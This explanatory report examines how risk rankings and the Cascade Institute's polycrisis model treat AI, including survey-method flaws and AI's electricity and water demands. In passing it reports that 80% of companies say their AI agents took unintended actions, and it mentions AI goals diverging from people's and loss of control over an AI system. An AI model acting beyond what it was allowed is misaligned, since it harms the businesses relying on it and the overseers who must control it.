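Foresight teams say their work influences governments. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that earlier editions of its study informed the National Security Strategy and the National Risk Assessment, and it offered the 2024 edition as evidence for the Strategic Defence Review. The Joint Research Centre (2024) says its scenarios for rural areas in 2040 directly informed the European Commission's long-term plans for them.

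These are the organisations' own accounts, and a study can "inform" a policy without changing it. Neither organisation names a decision or a budget that would have been different without the study, which would be stronger evidence. Neither example is specifically about AI. In the case of *Global Trends*, the government's priorities instead influenced the study, by helping to end it.

The problem extends beyond Europe and North America. The OECD's *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks* compares how Ireland, Israel, South Korea and the United States handle emerging risks. South Korea holds exercises to test its response to these risks, but the OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* found that it could do more to connect the exercises with strategic foresight. Without that connection, the exercises may leave out the unfamiliar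 emergencies that other officials are writing about.

The American law behind the RAND assessment connects study to action more directly, by requiring the government to add a strategy for catastrophes to its federal emergency plans and test it in a national exercise. But Willis and colleagues left AI out of their advice on response and recovery because they thought the ways it could cause a catastrophe were too unclear. They also recommend making plans for a danger once there is adequate evidence about it. The evidence on AI is among the weakest for the six dangers, so a plan for AI could come last, although they call for more research and for planning methods that can cope with lasting uncertainty.

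## What do risk rankings measure, and how far can they be trusted?

A risk ranking measures how worried a particular group of people is about a list of named risks at a particular time. It is good evidence of their opinions, but poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. Small changes in opinion or wording can move a risk many places up or down the list. The best-known ranking placed infectious disease lower just before Covid-19 than it had five years earlier.

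### What a score means

The World Economic Forum asks respondents for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk, but doesn't tell them whether to factor in how likely the risk is to happen. Someone who sees a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe could answer 7 because it would be terrible, or 2 because it is unlikely. In 2013 the Forum asked about likelihood and impact separately, as the UN does now.

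The UN's method scores likelihood from 1 to 7, so no risk can count as more than seven times as likely as another. Actual likelihoods differ by far more. A supervolcanic eruption is several hundred times more likely than a large asteroid impact, according to the rates in the RAND assessment. Two people whose estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 100 may therefore give it nearly the same score.

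The Forum also labels only the ends of its severity scale, "low" and "high", so one respondent may score a risk 7 and another 4 even if they expect the same harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, tied severity to sums of money. The researchers first set the threshold for a catastrophic loss at $10 billion, but learned from a pilot that this was too low because estimates of current damage already exceeded it.

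### Why lists disagree about AI

The risk managers Allianz surveyed ranked AI 2nd for 2026, while the Forum's respondents ranked it 30th for the next two years. Both groups could be right, because Allianz asked about threats to companies and the Forum asked about harm to the world. A chatbot that gives clients bad advice, for example, can ruin a firm without causing global harm.

Publishers also change what they count as a risk. In 2021 the Forum defined a global risk as one that could significantly harm "several countries or industries" within ten years, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The 2021 Global Risks Report*. By 2025 the definition was much stricter, requiring the harm to affect a significant proportion of the world's people, output or natural resources.

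Different kinds of respondents sometimes agree. Sustainability in the Digital Age's *Global Risks Perceptions Initiative* surveyed scientists for comparison with the Forum's business leaders, and both groups ranked the failure of climate action first. The subject a report covers can matter more than who is surveyed. In the World Academy of Art and Science's comparison of risk reports, Eurasia Group's top risk for 2026 is a political revolution in the United States, while the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, ranks climate change first. Eurasia Group considers only political risks, so its list was very unlikely to put climate change first.

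Category labels cause the most trouble for AI because publishers divide its harms differently. The Forum's list explicitly includes jobs lost to automation under unemployment, puts fabricated content under misinformation, and gives cyberattacks their own entry. It has no entry for autonomous weapons, so a respondent who fears them could give a higher score to AI, armed conflict or both. The Global Challenges Foundation counts AI only where armed forces use it to make decisions, as Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* explains. The Delphi study divided AI risk into 24 kinds, including misinformation, misuse and socioeconomic harm. Worry about the same fake video would therefore count as worry about misinformation in the Forum's survey and about AI in the Delphi study, but the Foundation would not count it unless the video misled a military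 commander.

These divisions distort the ranking most when each respondent has a single vote, as in the Forum's question about the current year, because people who worry about AI for different reasons split their votes among several entries. When the Forum averages severity scores instead, respondents can rate all of those entries as severe.

### How small differences become large jumps

In the UN's first survey, AI stood 17th, just below a group of risks with very similar scores:

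| Rank | Risk | Importance, out of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | Large-scale war | 32.6 |
| 11th | Biorisks | 32.3 |
| 12th | New pandemic | 32.1 |
| 13th | Collapse of the rule of law | 32.0 |
| 14th | Cybersecurity breakdown | 31.7 |
| 15th | Global financial crisis | 31.6 |
| 16th | Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 |
| 17th | AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 |

AI would have ranked 10th if it had scored 1.7 points more, for a total of 32.7, and the other scores had stayed the same. An increase of 0.15 in each of its average scores for likelihood and severity, from about 5.57 to 5.72, would have been enough. That would have happened if 15 in every 100 respondents had raised both their answers by one point.

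The same change would have had a different effect elsewhere in the list. A drop of 1.7 points would have moved AI down only four places, to 21st. Solar flares and other events in space, which came last with 23.4 points, could have gained 1.7 points and still come last. A rise of seven places is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how close together the scores were in that part of the list.

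Chance alone can move a risk several places in a ranking. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2013) puts the margins of error for the Forum's average scores in 2013 at 1 to 2% of each score. If the UN's scores had a margin of 2%, AI could have ranked anywhere from 15th to 20th. Such margins cover only chance differences in who answers, and do not correct for the Forum's habit of recruiting respondents from its own network.

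The Forum's current-year ranking does not show the gaps between risks, which vary widely in size. The World Economic Forum reports that, for 2026, the top two risks received 18% and 14% of the vote, AI came 8th with 4%, and the seven risks from 11th to 17th received about 2% each. If about 26 of the 1,302 respondents had not voted for AI, it would have ranked somewhere between 10th and 17th.

### When the list itself changes

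A risk's rank can also change if a survey groups risks differently, even if respondents' opinions stay the same. New pandemics and biorisks both scored above AI in the UN survey. If the UN had merged them into one entry that still outscored AI, AI would have risen to 16th.

Such changes are common in the Forum's list. *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point* (2017) found that around 20 risks disappeared or merged with others between 2013 and 2017. "Unmanageable inflation or deflation" became two risks, and urban planning moved from the environmental category to another. Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network*, show that severe income disparity had no entry from 2015 to 2017. Inequality has since returned to the list, but anyone plotting its rank over time would have to guess the values for the missing years.

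The Forum made further changes in the 2025 edition, separating inequality from lack of economic opportunity, merging terrorism into armed conflict and adding "online harms". It also moved the concentration of technological power from the technological risks to the economic ones, so a reader who counted technological risks to judge concern about AI would have missed that risk.

Technology is the hardest category to track over time. In 2006 it covered nanotechnology, electromagnetic fields, "pervasive computing" and the convergence of different technologies. According to the World Economic Forum, long-term perceptions of technological risks have been among the most volatile over 20 years, partly because the entries are so new. AI's rank on the ten-year horizon has been unusually steady, at 5th or 6th, but three editions are too few to show that it will stay there.

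### How the surveys have performed

Covid-19 was the hardest test of the Forum's survey. The World Economic Forum's *The World Needs to Wake Up to Long-Term Risks* (2021) points out that the Forum had warned about pandemics for 15 years, and infectious disease had featured in every edition of its report. But respondents had come to pay it less attention. In 2015, after the Ebola and H1N1 outbreaks, they ranked infectious disease 2nd for impact, according to GARP, an association of risk professionals. GARP says it had left the top ten by January 2020, while the Forum says it ranked 10th.

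The World Economic Forum (2020) reported that respondents expected the top risks for 2020 to be economic confrontations and domestic political polarization. Knutson (2020), in *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*, notes that the report came out on 15 January, eight days before the lockdown of Wuhan, and did not mention Covid-19. A year later, respondents ranked infectious disease first for impact.

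The danger of a pandemic grew while its rank fell, as Børge Brende, the Forum's president at the time, acknowledged. This is a more serious failure than not predicting a particular virus, which no yearly survey could have done. In StrategicRISK's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk*, Brende blames the human tendency "to feel most threatened by what feels closest". This is similar to what psychologists call the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind.

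Rankings of financial risk also depend too heavily on recent events for a ten-year forecast. Respondents ranked a burst asset bubble among the worst long-term risks during the crisis of 2007–2008 and just after it, then ranked it lower as the economy recovered.

Survey respondents do not always take even recent news into account. The Forum concedes that respondents to its 2023 edition overlooked armed conflict as a leading two-year risk, though Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine seven months before the survey closed. They were more worried about the cost of living. Two years later, armed conflict ranked first among risks for the current year, with 23% of the vote.

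People can easily invent reasons for such movements afterwards. The World Economic Forum published its 2011 edition in January, before the Syrian civil war began in March, yet it suggests that the war's outbreak helped move armed conflict from 24th in 2010 to 7th in 2011. Explanations for AI's movements should be treated with the same suspicion, including the plausible one that ChatGPT caused them. If ChatGPT did make people more worried, their reaction may have been reasonable, because they learned something new from its release about what AI could do.

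Researchers who compared the Forum's scores with actual events have reached conflicting conclusions. Szymanski and colleagues used news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to record which of the Forum's 50 risks were under way in each month from 2000 to 2012. They then turned the experts' average likelihood score, *L*, which ran from 1 to 5, into a ten-year probability:

p = (L − 1) / 4

A score of 3 thus meant a 50% chance. These probabilities fitted the record almost exactly as well as a version adjusted to fit it best, and much better than a model that treated all risks alike. But the experts gave their scores for the 2013 edition, after the events were over, so they may have been describing the preceding decade, even though Szymanski and colleagues called the scores a "nearly perfect forecast".

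The same study offers some support for the idea of a polycrisis, because the model fitted better when one risk could set off others connected to it. However, including the number of experts who had named each connection did not improve the fit. That is a reason to distrust the Forum's maps of linked risks, which show a link as stronger if more respondents chose it.

*Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases* is much more critical. It examines the Forum's reports from 2006 to 2024 and finds that the likelihood scores did not match historical shocks in most categories of risk. It also finds that, compared with what respondents said, the reports' text overemphasises the economy and neglects ecological damage. This analysis deserves more weight than the favourable one because it covers many editions rather than one. Neither can show how well respondents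 judge AI, because the first ten-year ranking of AI covers the period to 2034.

In surveys of the general public, too, reported worry does not always match experience of harm. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, polls roughly 140,000 people in about 140 countries for its World Risk Poll. Onanaye reports in *Revisiting the forecasts made in the 2019 World Risk Poll report* that worry about harm from food fell by five percentage points between 2019 and 2023, and worry about water by six. Yet the share of people who had suffered serious harm from either, or knew someone who had, barely changed.

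Rankings have one advantage over numerical forecasts. Niu and colleagues argue that groups often judge relative probabilities well even when their absolute estimates are inaccurate. Respondents might therefore be right that AI is more dangerous than inflation even if they have no idea how likely a disaster is. But this helps only if they agree on what each label means.

### Events, processes and causes

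The Cascade Institute objects to the lists' design as well as their accuracy. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) criticizes many risk reports for mixing sudden events with long processes, confusing possible harm with present harm, and explaining little about how the dangers cause one another.

All three complaints apply to AI. The Forum's entry covers both an AI error that suddenly shuts down a power grid and a loss of office jobs over ten years. A government would need an emergency plan for the power cut and a labour policy for the job losses. The UN asked how likely misinformation was to do harm by 2050, although most respondents thought it was already doing so. That made the likelihood question pointless for them, but it was still the main question about a disaster caused by AI.

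The complaint about causes is slightly less fair because the Forum and the UN do ask about them, but they collect only opinions. Stockholm University's *Five reasons current risk assessments don't work* adds that assessments often miss indirect and distant effects, and that the past can be a misleading guide to future risks.

Lawrence and colleagues are promoting their own framework, in which AI is one of 14 slow stresses on global systems, but their criticism holds even if readers reject that framework.

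### Perceptions, priorities and AI's rise

Publishers reply that perceptions matter because they shape what people do. The United Nations accepts that technical assessments are important but argues that perceptions reflect what people value and determine whether they will support a policy. This is a good reason to run the surveys, since a minister who wants money for AI safety, for example, needs to know whether business leaders and other governments care about it.

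Accuracy also matters more if rankings influence priorities, because a misleading one can lead governments to neglect a danger. Brende warned that this can happen to risks that drop out of sight. The UN's defence justifies using a ranking to find out what leaders will support, but not to decide how much should be spent on a danger.

A rise in AI's ranking is stronger evidence of growing concern if its score also rose, the wording stayed the same, similar people answered, and other surveys show the same movement. In 2026, concern about AI rose in the AXA, Allianz and UN surveys and in the Forum's current-year vote. A change of label at one publisher cannot explain all of these increases, so people in business and international institutions very probably did become more worried about AI.

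Respondents' agreement is much weaker evidence that AI became more dangerous, because they follow the same news and may make the same mistakes. Surveying more people who follow that news does little to correct shared errors. Evidence of greater danger has to come from sources other than respondents' opinions, such as accident records, insurance claims and tests of what AI systems can do.

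## How does the Cascade Institute fit AI into its model of polycrisis?

The Cascade Institute treats the spread of AI as a stress, a slow process that weakens the world's systems and makes it easier for a sudden event to push them into crisis. In 2025 its researchers argued that AI strains six of nine vital global systems, as many as climate change does. They have explained these links in some detail but have not measured how much AI weakens any system. AI fits the model imperfectly because it can advance in sudden jumps and can itself cause the event that starts a crisis.

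### How a stress becomes a crisis

A hospital network has busy and quiet weeks, but staff usually keep it within familiar limits by working overtime or postponing routine operations. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence and colleagues compare such a system to a ball that rolls around in a valley and keeps falling back towards the bottom. Their model describes a crisis in four steps:

1. One or more stresses build up over years or decades and weaken whatever keeps the system stable. The valley becomes shallower.
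2. A trigger, such as a bankruptcy or an assassination, pushes the ball out of the valley.
3. The system behaves erratically and harms many people. This period is the crisis.
4. The crisis ends when the ball settles again, either in the old valley or in a new one.

Stresses and triggers act on very different timescales. *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024), the institute's guide for governments and companies, describes triggers as acting over seconds to weeks.

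The institute's example is Covid-19. In *Global Systemic Stresses*, Lawrence and colleagues identify the trigger as the virus's jump to humans and its rapid spread. This trigger caused a pandemic because several stresses already existed. People and animals were coming into contact in more places, transport networks could carry a virus around the world quickly, and many healthcare facilities were in poor condition. After the crisis, health systems returned roughly to their old state, but with new stresses such as exhausted staff and false beliefs about vaccines. The crisis could also have left them in lasting collapse or much better prepared.

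The institute focuses on stresses because triggers are common and hard to predict. For example, lightning and unattended campfires have always started fires, so they don't explain why Canada's record wildfires in 2023 were so much worse, although some leaders blamed them at the time.

The model does not class a stable situation as a crisis, however harmful it is. Slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering for centuries, but Lawrence and colleagues do not call them crises because they were stable. By the same reasoning, a dictatorship that used AI surveillance to stay in power indefinitely would not be a crisis once it had become stable.

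### Four tests for a global stress

Lawrence and colleagues require a global stress to have four features:

- It is a process rather than a single event.
- It demonstrably weakens a system's ability to recover from shocks, for example by making recovery slower or more expensive.
- It continues for years or decades.
- It spans several continents or affects most of humanity.

AI is clearly spreading worldwide and seems likely to keep spreading for decades, although ChatGPT was released only four years ago. The second test is much harder to pass because it requires evidence that systems now recover less well than they used to. Lawrence and colleagues give many reasons to expect AI to make recovery worse, but no example of a system that takes longer to recover because of AI.

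### How crises become linked

Lawrence and colleagues describe three main ways crises become linked. They adapted these from the work of ecologists who compared 30 kinds of abrupt change in ecosystems, such as a forest turning into grassland. An early version of their article, *The Causal Mechanisms of Global Polycrisis* (2023), set out all three.

Two systems can share a stress. An ageing population, for example, puts more demand on hospitals and leaves the economy with fewer workers. A crisis in one system can also affect another, as when heavy government spending to support people through the pandemic helped trigger inflation.

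In a feedback loop, two or more problems keep worsening one another. Economic turmoil can help nationalist leaders win power, and their attempts to cut ties with the world economy can deepen the turmoil. The leaders may then blame foreigners and become even more popular. These loops are the most dangerous kind of link because they can grow until institutions lose control of them.

The institute presents AI mainly as a shared stress. A shared stress is not enough on its own to create a polycrisis, because the crises it causes must also affect each other. If AI caused mass unemployment in one country and a cyberattack on the power grid in another, each crisis might do just as much damage without the other.

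Feedback can also calm a crisis. Lawrence and colleagues give the example of a stock market crash that knocks out communications, which slows panic selling. But the feedback diagrams in their guide show only loops that make things worse. A reader who relied on them would miss ways AI could interrupt a loop, such as by helping doctors detect an outbreak early.

### From "large language model artificial intelligence" to AI in general

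AI had only a small part in the institute's early work. The 2024 article by Lawrence and colleagues mentions AI as a force transforming the information system, with unclear effects on jobs, decision-making and security.

AI then appeared in a "preliminary" list of 12 global stresses on the institute's website, as "propagation of large language model artificial intelligence". Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The list is undated, but this version refers to the April 2024 guide, so it must be from then or later, and it probably came before the institute published a longer list in September 2025.

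The Cascade Institute described three aspects of the AI stress in the earlier list, all "still nascent". AI could displace office and manual workers. It could intensify cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance. It could also cause harm in critical systems, either because its goals differ from people's or through "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems.

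The September 2025 list has 14 stresses. Lawrence and colleagues added toxic pollution and economic inequality, and shortened the name of the AI entry to "propagation of artificial intelligence". The entry also covers "related breakthrough technologies" such as nanotechnology and bioengineering. It adds arms races and energy and water use to the earlier concerns. It also mentions existential risks, which could come from a sudden catastrophe or build up gradually.

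Lawrence and colleagues chose the 14 stresses after reviewing reports by other organisations, including the World Economic Forum, the UN, AXA and Eurasia Group, so AI's place on the list does not independently confirm the risk rankings. The researchers applied their own definitions to this material, but if the reports exaggerated or overlooked something about AI, the new list could easily contain the same mistake.

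### The six systems AI is said to strain

Lawrence and colleagues divide the world into nine systems: climate, ecology, health, food, energy, infrastructure, the economy, social order and governance, and world order. They argue that AI's effects begin in infrastructure and spread to five of the other systems.

| System | Main ways AI strains it | Figures offered as support |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | People automate essential services with systems they don't fully understand, and cyberattacks become more dangerous | Expert opinion on whether AI will be able to explain its decisions by 2028 |
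| Economy | AI displaces workers, widens inequality and could make finance more connected and opaque | Expert forecast of automation; estimate of jobs exposed to AI |
| World order | Rival powers race to develop AI, take fewer precautions and compete for chips and minerals | None |
| Social order and governance | AI spreads falsehoods, weakens trust and helps governments watch and control people | None |
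| Energy | Data centres need large amounts of electricity and can push up its price | Forecast of demand in 2030 |
| Food | Data centres use water that farms may need | None |

For the economy, Lawrence and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060, and such a large change suggests that the experts were very unsure. The International Labour Organization estimates that one in four people work in occupations exposed to AI, but this is not an estimate of how many will lose their jobs. None of these figures measures a loss of resilience.

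AI is tied with climate heating, changing energy supply and political polarization for affecting the most systems. Lawrence and colleagues warn that this count doesn't measure how severe the effects are. On their list, financial interconnectedness strains only three systems, yet it helped a crisis in American mortgages bring the world's banks close to collapse in 2008.

The count also depends on how the researchers sorted AI's effects. They put AI-assisted bioterrorism under world order, although an attack would also threaten health. They put the carbon emissions of data centres under energy, although emissions also affect the climate. If they had also counted these effects under health and climate, the total would be eight systems and AI would rank first without a tie.

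The 14 stresses overlap as well. AI-made falsehoods contribute to the AI stress, but Lawrence and colleagues say these falsehoods also worsen polarization, a separate stress. AI's demand for electricity also adds to the stress on energy supply. The institute's guide advises analysts to keep the parts of a diagram separate and logically independent. An analyst who used all 14 stresses in one diagram would have to decide where AI's effects end and the other stresses begin, or risk counting the same harm twice.

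### Five general weaknesses

Lawrence and colleagues also list five "generic stresses" that can make any complex system fragile. They see these stresses most clearly in food, energy and the economy, but all five can help explain how AI could cause trouble.

*Homogenization* makes the parts of a system too alike. If most hospitals use the same AI model to read scans, they may all miss the same rare tumour. Uniformity also lets the developer correct the error everywhere with one update, so it is most dangerous when the fault does damage before anyone notices.

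*Hyper-connection* occurs when information or goods move through a system faster than people can deal with them. In a study for the same institute, *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions*, Collins (2026) cites cases in which AI-generated content and automated trading together moved share prices by 3–7% before people could check the facts. In 2023 a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a brief dip in the American stock market. The quick recovery suggests the market was still resilient enough to absorb a small shock.

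*Concentration* makes a system depend on a few hubs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to Collins. In March 2026, Iranian drone strikes on data centres in the United Arab Emirates disrupted banking, payments and business software in the region.

*Growth and scaling* can overload an organisation, because its managers eventually receive more information than they can handle. A company that deploys thousands of AI agents could have this problem if people have to check the agents' work. In one study Collins cites, 80% of companies reported that their agents had taken unintended actions, though this figure doesn't show how often that happened or how serious the actions were. AI may also relieve this stress by summarising information for overworked managers.

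*Dispersion of power* lets small groups disrupt whole societies. In February 2026, security researchers used an AI agent to break into the AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey and gain access to 46.5 million chat messages. They were testing the platform's defences, but their company's chief executive expects criminals to use the same methods.

AI thus counts as a stress both because it concentrates power and because it disperses it. It can do both at once, by giving power to a few cloud companies and to many small groups of hackers. But Lawrence and colleagues don't specify how much concentration or dispersion a system can safely bear. Without such limits, almost any change in who holds power could pass as evidence that AI is weakening the system.

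### From a drought to a fall in share prices

Collins published his study in June 2026 for the Global Risk Institute, which serves the financial industry. He argues that Canadian banks, insurers and pension funds are exposed to AI in three ways: they use it in their work, they invest in it, and they suffer from its wider effects on politics and society. He illustrates how these dangers could combine with what he calls a "plausible scenario":

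1. A severe drought strikes a region with many data centres. Water for cooling runs short just as air conditioning strains the power grid.
2. The data centres reduce their operations, and customers begin to doubt that cloud services are reliable.
3. The drought continues, and financial services that depend on AI start to work less well.
4. The public notices how much water and power AI uses. Opposition grows, and governments restrict water use and demand stricter environmental reviews of new data centres.
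5. Investors conclude that the industry will grow more slowly than they had expected, and share prices in the sector fall.
6. The losses spread to banks and funds that own these shares, either directly or through funds that track the whole market.

Collins gives evidence that several of these steps are plausible. Backup generators can run a data centre for hours, but not for the days or weeks that a major power failure could last. One study found that local opposition blocked or stalled at least $156 billion of American data centre projects in 2025. Seven technology companies make up more than 30% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a fund that tracks the index has a large stake in AI. A fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares in February 2026 pulled the index down.

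This evidence shows that each link is possible, but not that the whole sequence is likely. Collins gives no probabilities. If, for illustration, each step after the drought had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the full sequence would follow about a third of such droughts. With a 50% chance at each step, it would follow about 3%.

A simple chain also leaves out other routes to a market fall. Voters might object to data centres during a drought even if no bank had lost its AI services, and the resulting restrictions alone could lower share prices. A market fall is therefore more likely than the full six-step sequence. Collins cites an estimate that a burst AI bubble could destroy more than $30 trillion, but that estimate is for a general collapse in AI valuations, not the effects of a drought.

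The scenario also leaves out anything that would ease the crisis. For example, cloud companies might move some work to data centres elsewhere, and falling share prices could discourage companies from building more, which would leave more water for other users. Collins does discuss cooling methods that use less water, although some need more electricity and would add to the strain on the grid.

AI contributes a stress to this crisis rather than starting it, because banks have come to depend on data centres, and the drought exposes that weakness. The drought is difficult to place in the model. The institute's guide uses drought as an example of a stress, with lightning as the trigger that starts a forest fire. In Collins's scenario, drought acts as a trigger, although it lasts much longer than a few weeks. Whether something is a stress or a trigger seems to depend partly on where the analyst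 begins the sequence of events.

### Can AI be a trigger?

The institute lists AI only as a stress, but events involving AI could be triggers. Collins suggests that an AI-assisted act of terrorism or a well-publicised loss of control over an AI system could make investors rapidly reassess the whole industry.

A stress can become a trigger without any separate event. Lawrence and colleagues compare this to the straw that broke the camel's back. For example, AI's demand for electricity might strain a power grid for years, until one more data centre overloads it.

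This is a minor problem for the model, because "AI" refers to both a long process and many separate events. The institute could keep the spread of AI on its list of stresses and classify an AI accident as a trigger. The speed of AI's progress is a bigger problem. The institute recommends studying stresses because they change slowly and are therefore fairly predictable, but AI can change a great deal in a single month. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, had found thousands of software flaws, the US treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called an urgent meeting with the heads of large banks. Ageing populations and rising temperatures do not produce such surprises, so methods that work for those stresses may give too little warning about AI.

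### Measured links and argued links

The institute's researchers are fairly open about how little they have measured. Lawrence and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the relationships between global crises "remain opaque and underexplored", and called for reliable measurements of the causes. But the institute's guide lets analysts draw diagrams from surveys, expert opinion and even intuition. The institute distinguishes causes from effects more carefully than the World Economic Forum does in its survey-based maps of linked risks, but the arrows in the institute's diagrams may have no better evidence behind them than the links in the Forum's maps.

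Lawrence and colleagues suggest data for tracking each stress. For AI, they recommend databases of AI incidents and cyberattacks, and an index that rates the safety efforts of seven AI companies. These sources could show whether AI is causing more harm or whether companies are taking more care. They don't show whether power grids, banks or governments are becoming less able to recover, which the institute's own definition requires of a stress. Lawrence and colleagues call their work a starting point and leave measuring trends to later research.

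The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* examines the links more systematically, using cross-impact balance analysis to explore what the world could look like in 2040. This method checks which conditions in different systems could last side by side. For example, a future with rapid AI growth and permanent electricity shortages might fail the check because the shortages would slow the growth. A scenario that passes is consistent, but it may still never happen. The institute plans to let other research groups modify the model, which would allow them to test whether its conclusions change under different assumptions about how one system affects another.

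### How the model could be shown wrong

Some of the institute's claims are almost impossible to disprove. Its researchers write that if stresses keep getting worse, one trigger or another will "almost inevitably" cause a crisis. They can always explain the absence of a crisis by saying that the right trigger has not yet arrived, and after a crisis they can look back and find a stress and a trigger that fit. The guide makes these explanations easier by defining a trigger by its result, so a shock the system absorbs does not count as one.

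The claim that AI weakens a system's ability to recover is easier to test. A financial regulator could record how long each bank takes to restore its services after computer failures of similar size. If banks that relied heavily on AI recovered as quickly and cheaply as otherwise similar banks that used little of it, that would be evidence against the claim for banking. Slower recovery at the banks that relied heavily on AI would support it. The regulator would also have to check whether failures were hitting many banks at once more often than before, because comparing individual banks might not reveal a weakness they all share.

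The institute's advice on forecasting could be tested in a similar way. Lawrence and colleagues recommend using stress indicators to detect when systems are near a critical threshold, so that people can act earlier. To test this for AI, they would have to name the indicator, the threshold and a time limit in advance. Lawrence and colleagues conceded in their 2024 guide that no stress analysis had precisely predicted when and where a system would tip into crisis. Researchers would also need to count false alarms, since an indicator that always signalled danger would never miss a crisis.

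## Does AI worsen the climate and resource crises?

AI worsens climate change slightly through its electricity use, and strains power grids and water supplies much more where companies build large data centres. Its indirect effects could be larger. AI could make oil cheaper to extract, encourage people to travel and buy more, or lead companies to build gas plants that run for decades. It could also save several times as much energy as data centres use. Researchers have measured the direct effects fairly well but know much less about the indirect ones.

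### Electricity and emissions

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030. In November 2026, the agency put the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

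The table compares these figures with the world totals in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* and Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

| Electricity use | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 28,600 TWh | 33,600 TWh |
| All data centres | 485 TWh (1.7%) | about 1,000 TWh (3.0%) |
| AI-focused data centres (rough estimate) | 190 TWh (0.7%) | 580 TWh (1.7%) |

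Data centres also handle email, banking and video streaming, so AI accounts for only part of their consumption. The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will triple their electricity use by 2030. It also projects that AI facilities will account for about three-quarters of the growth in data centres' consumption, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The last row combines these projections, which together imply that AI-focused sites used roughly 190 TWh in 2025.

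All data centres together account for about a tenth of the expected growth in world electricity use between 2025 and 2030. Most of the rest comes from industry, electric vehicles, appliances and air conditioning.

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. The IEA calculates that replacing every ordinary internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year. Total consumption is still rising because more people use AI and because making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before.

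The IEA projects that carbon dioxide emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030 while their electricity use doubles (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Each unit of electricity would therefore cause about 15% less carbon dioxide than it does now. By 2030, gas should supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres and coal nearly half of that for Chinese AI data centres, while renewables should meet about 70% of data centres' needs in the European Union.

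The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, or around 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. Power stations produce a little over a third of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide, so data centres would produce less than 1% of it. Evans notes in *IEA* (2026) that the world's emissions may have peaked in 2025, during the data centre boom. Data centres make it harder to cut emissions, but they do not determine whether the world's emissions rise or fall.

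These figures leave out emissions from making the equipment. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment for the German Informatics Society, collects estimates of these emissions. Making the hardware accounted for 11% of the emissions of Large 2, a model from the French company Mistral, and for 22% of the emissions from developing BLOOM, an earlier language model. That share will grow if data centres switch to cleaner electricity but chip factories do not.

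Mining for electronics also does serious local damage. Tin mining has harmed coral reefs in Indonesia, and tantalum mining has contributed to deforestation in the Democratic Republic of Congo. But there is little data on the materials in AI servers, so AI's share of this damage is hard to estimate. Generative AI could produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030. Even the higher figure averages less than 1% of the 62 million tonnes of electronic waste the world produces a year.

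### Local strain on grids and water

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they cluster in a few places, where their share can be large. A typical AI-focused data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest under construction will use 20 times as much, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in Britain could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand.

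Developers will not build all of these projects, and they often request larger grid connections than they need at first. Grid operators still have to decide how much new capacity to prepare. Building too little may make electricity scarce and expensive, while building too much may leave other customers paying for power lines that nobody needs.

The IEA argues that data centres do not necessarily raise electricity prices. Where there is spare capacity, a large customer with steady demand can help pay for existing power plants and lines, which lowers the cost for everyone else. A new data centre can require expensive investment where capacity is short. Who pays depends on the rules governments set. The power use of AI servers can also swing repeatedly by more than half their capacity within a second, so data centres need batteries to smooth it out.

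Estimates of AI's water use vary widely. Google reports that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app uses 0.26 millilitres of water, while Mistral reports 45 millilitres for an answer of about 300 words. Much of the difference arises because Google counted only the water that cools its data centres, while Mistral also counted indirect uses such as electricity generation.

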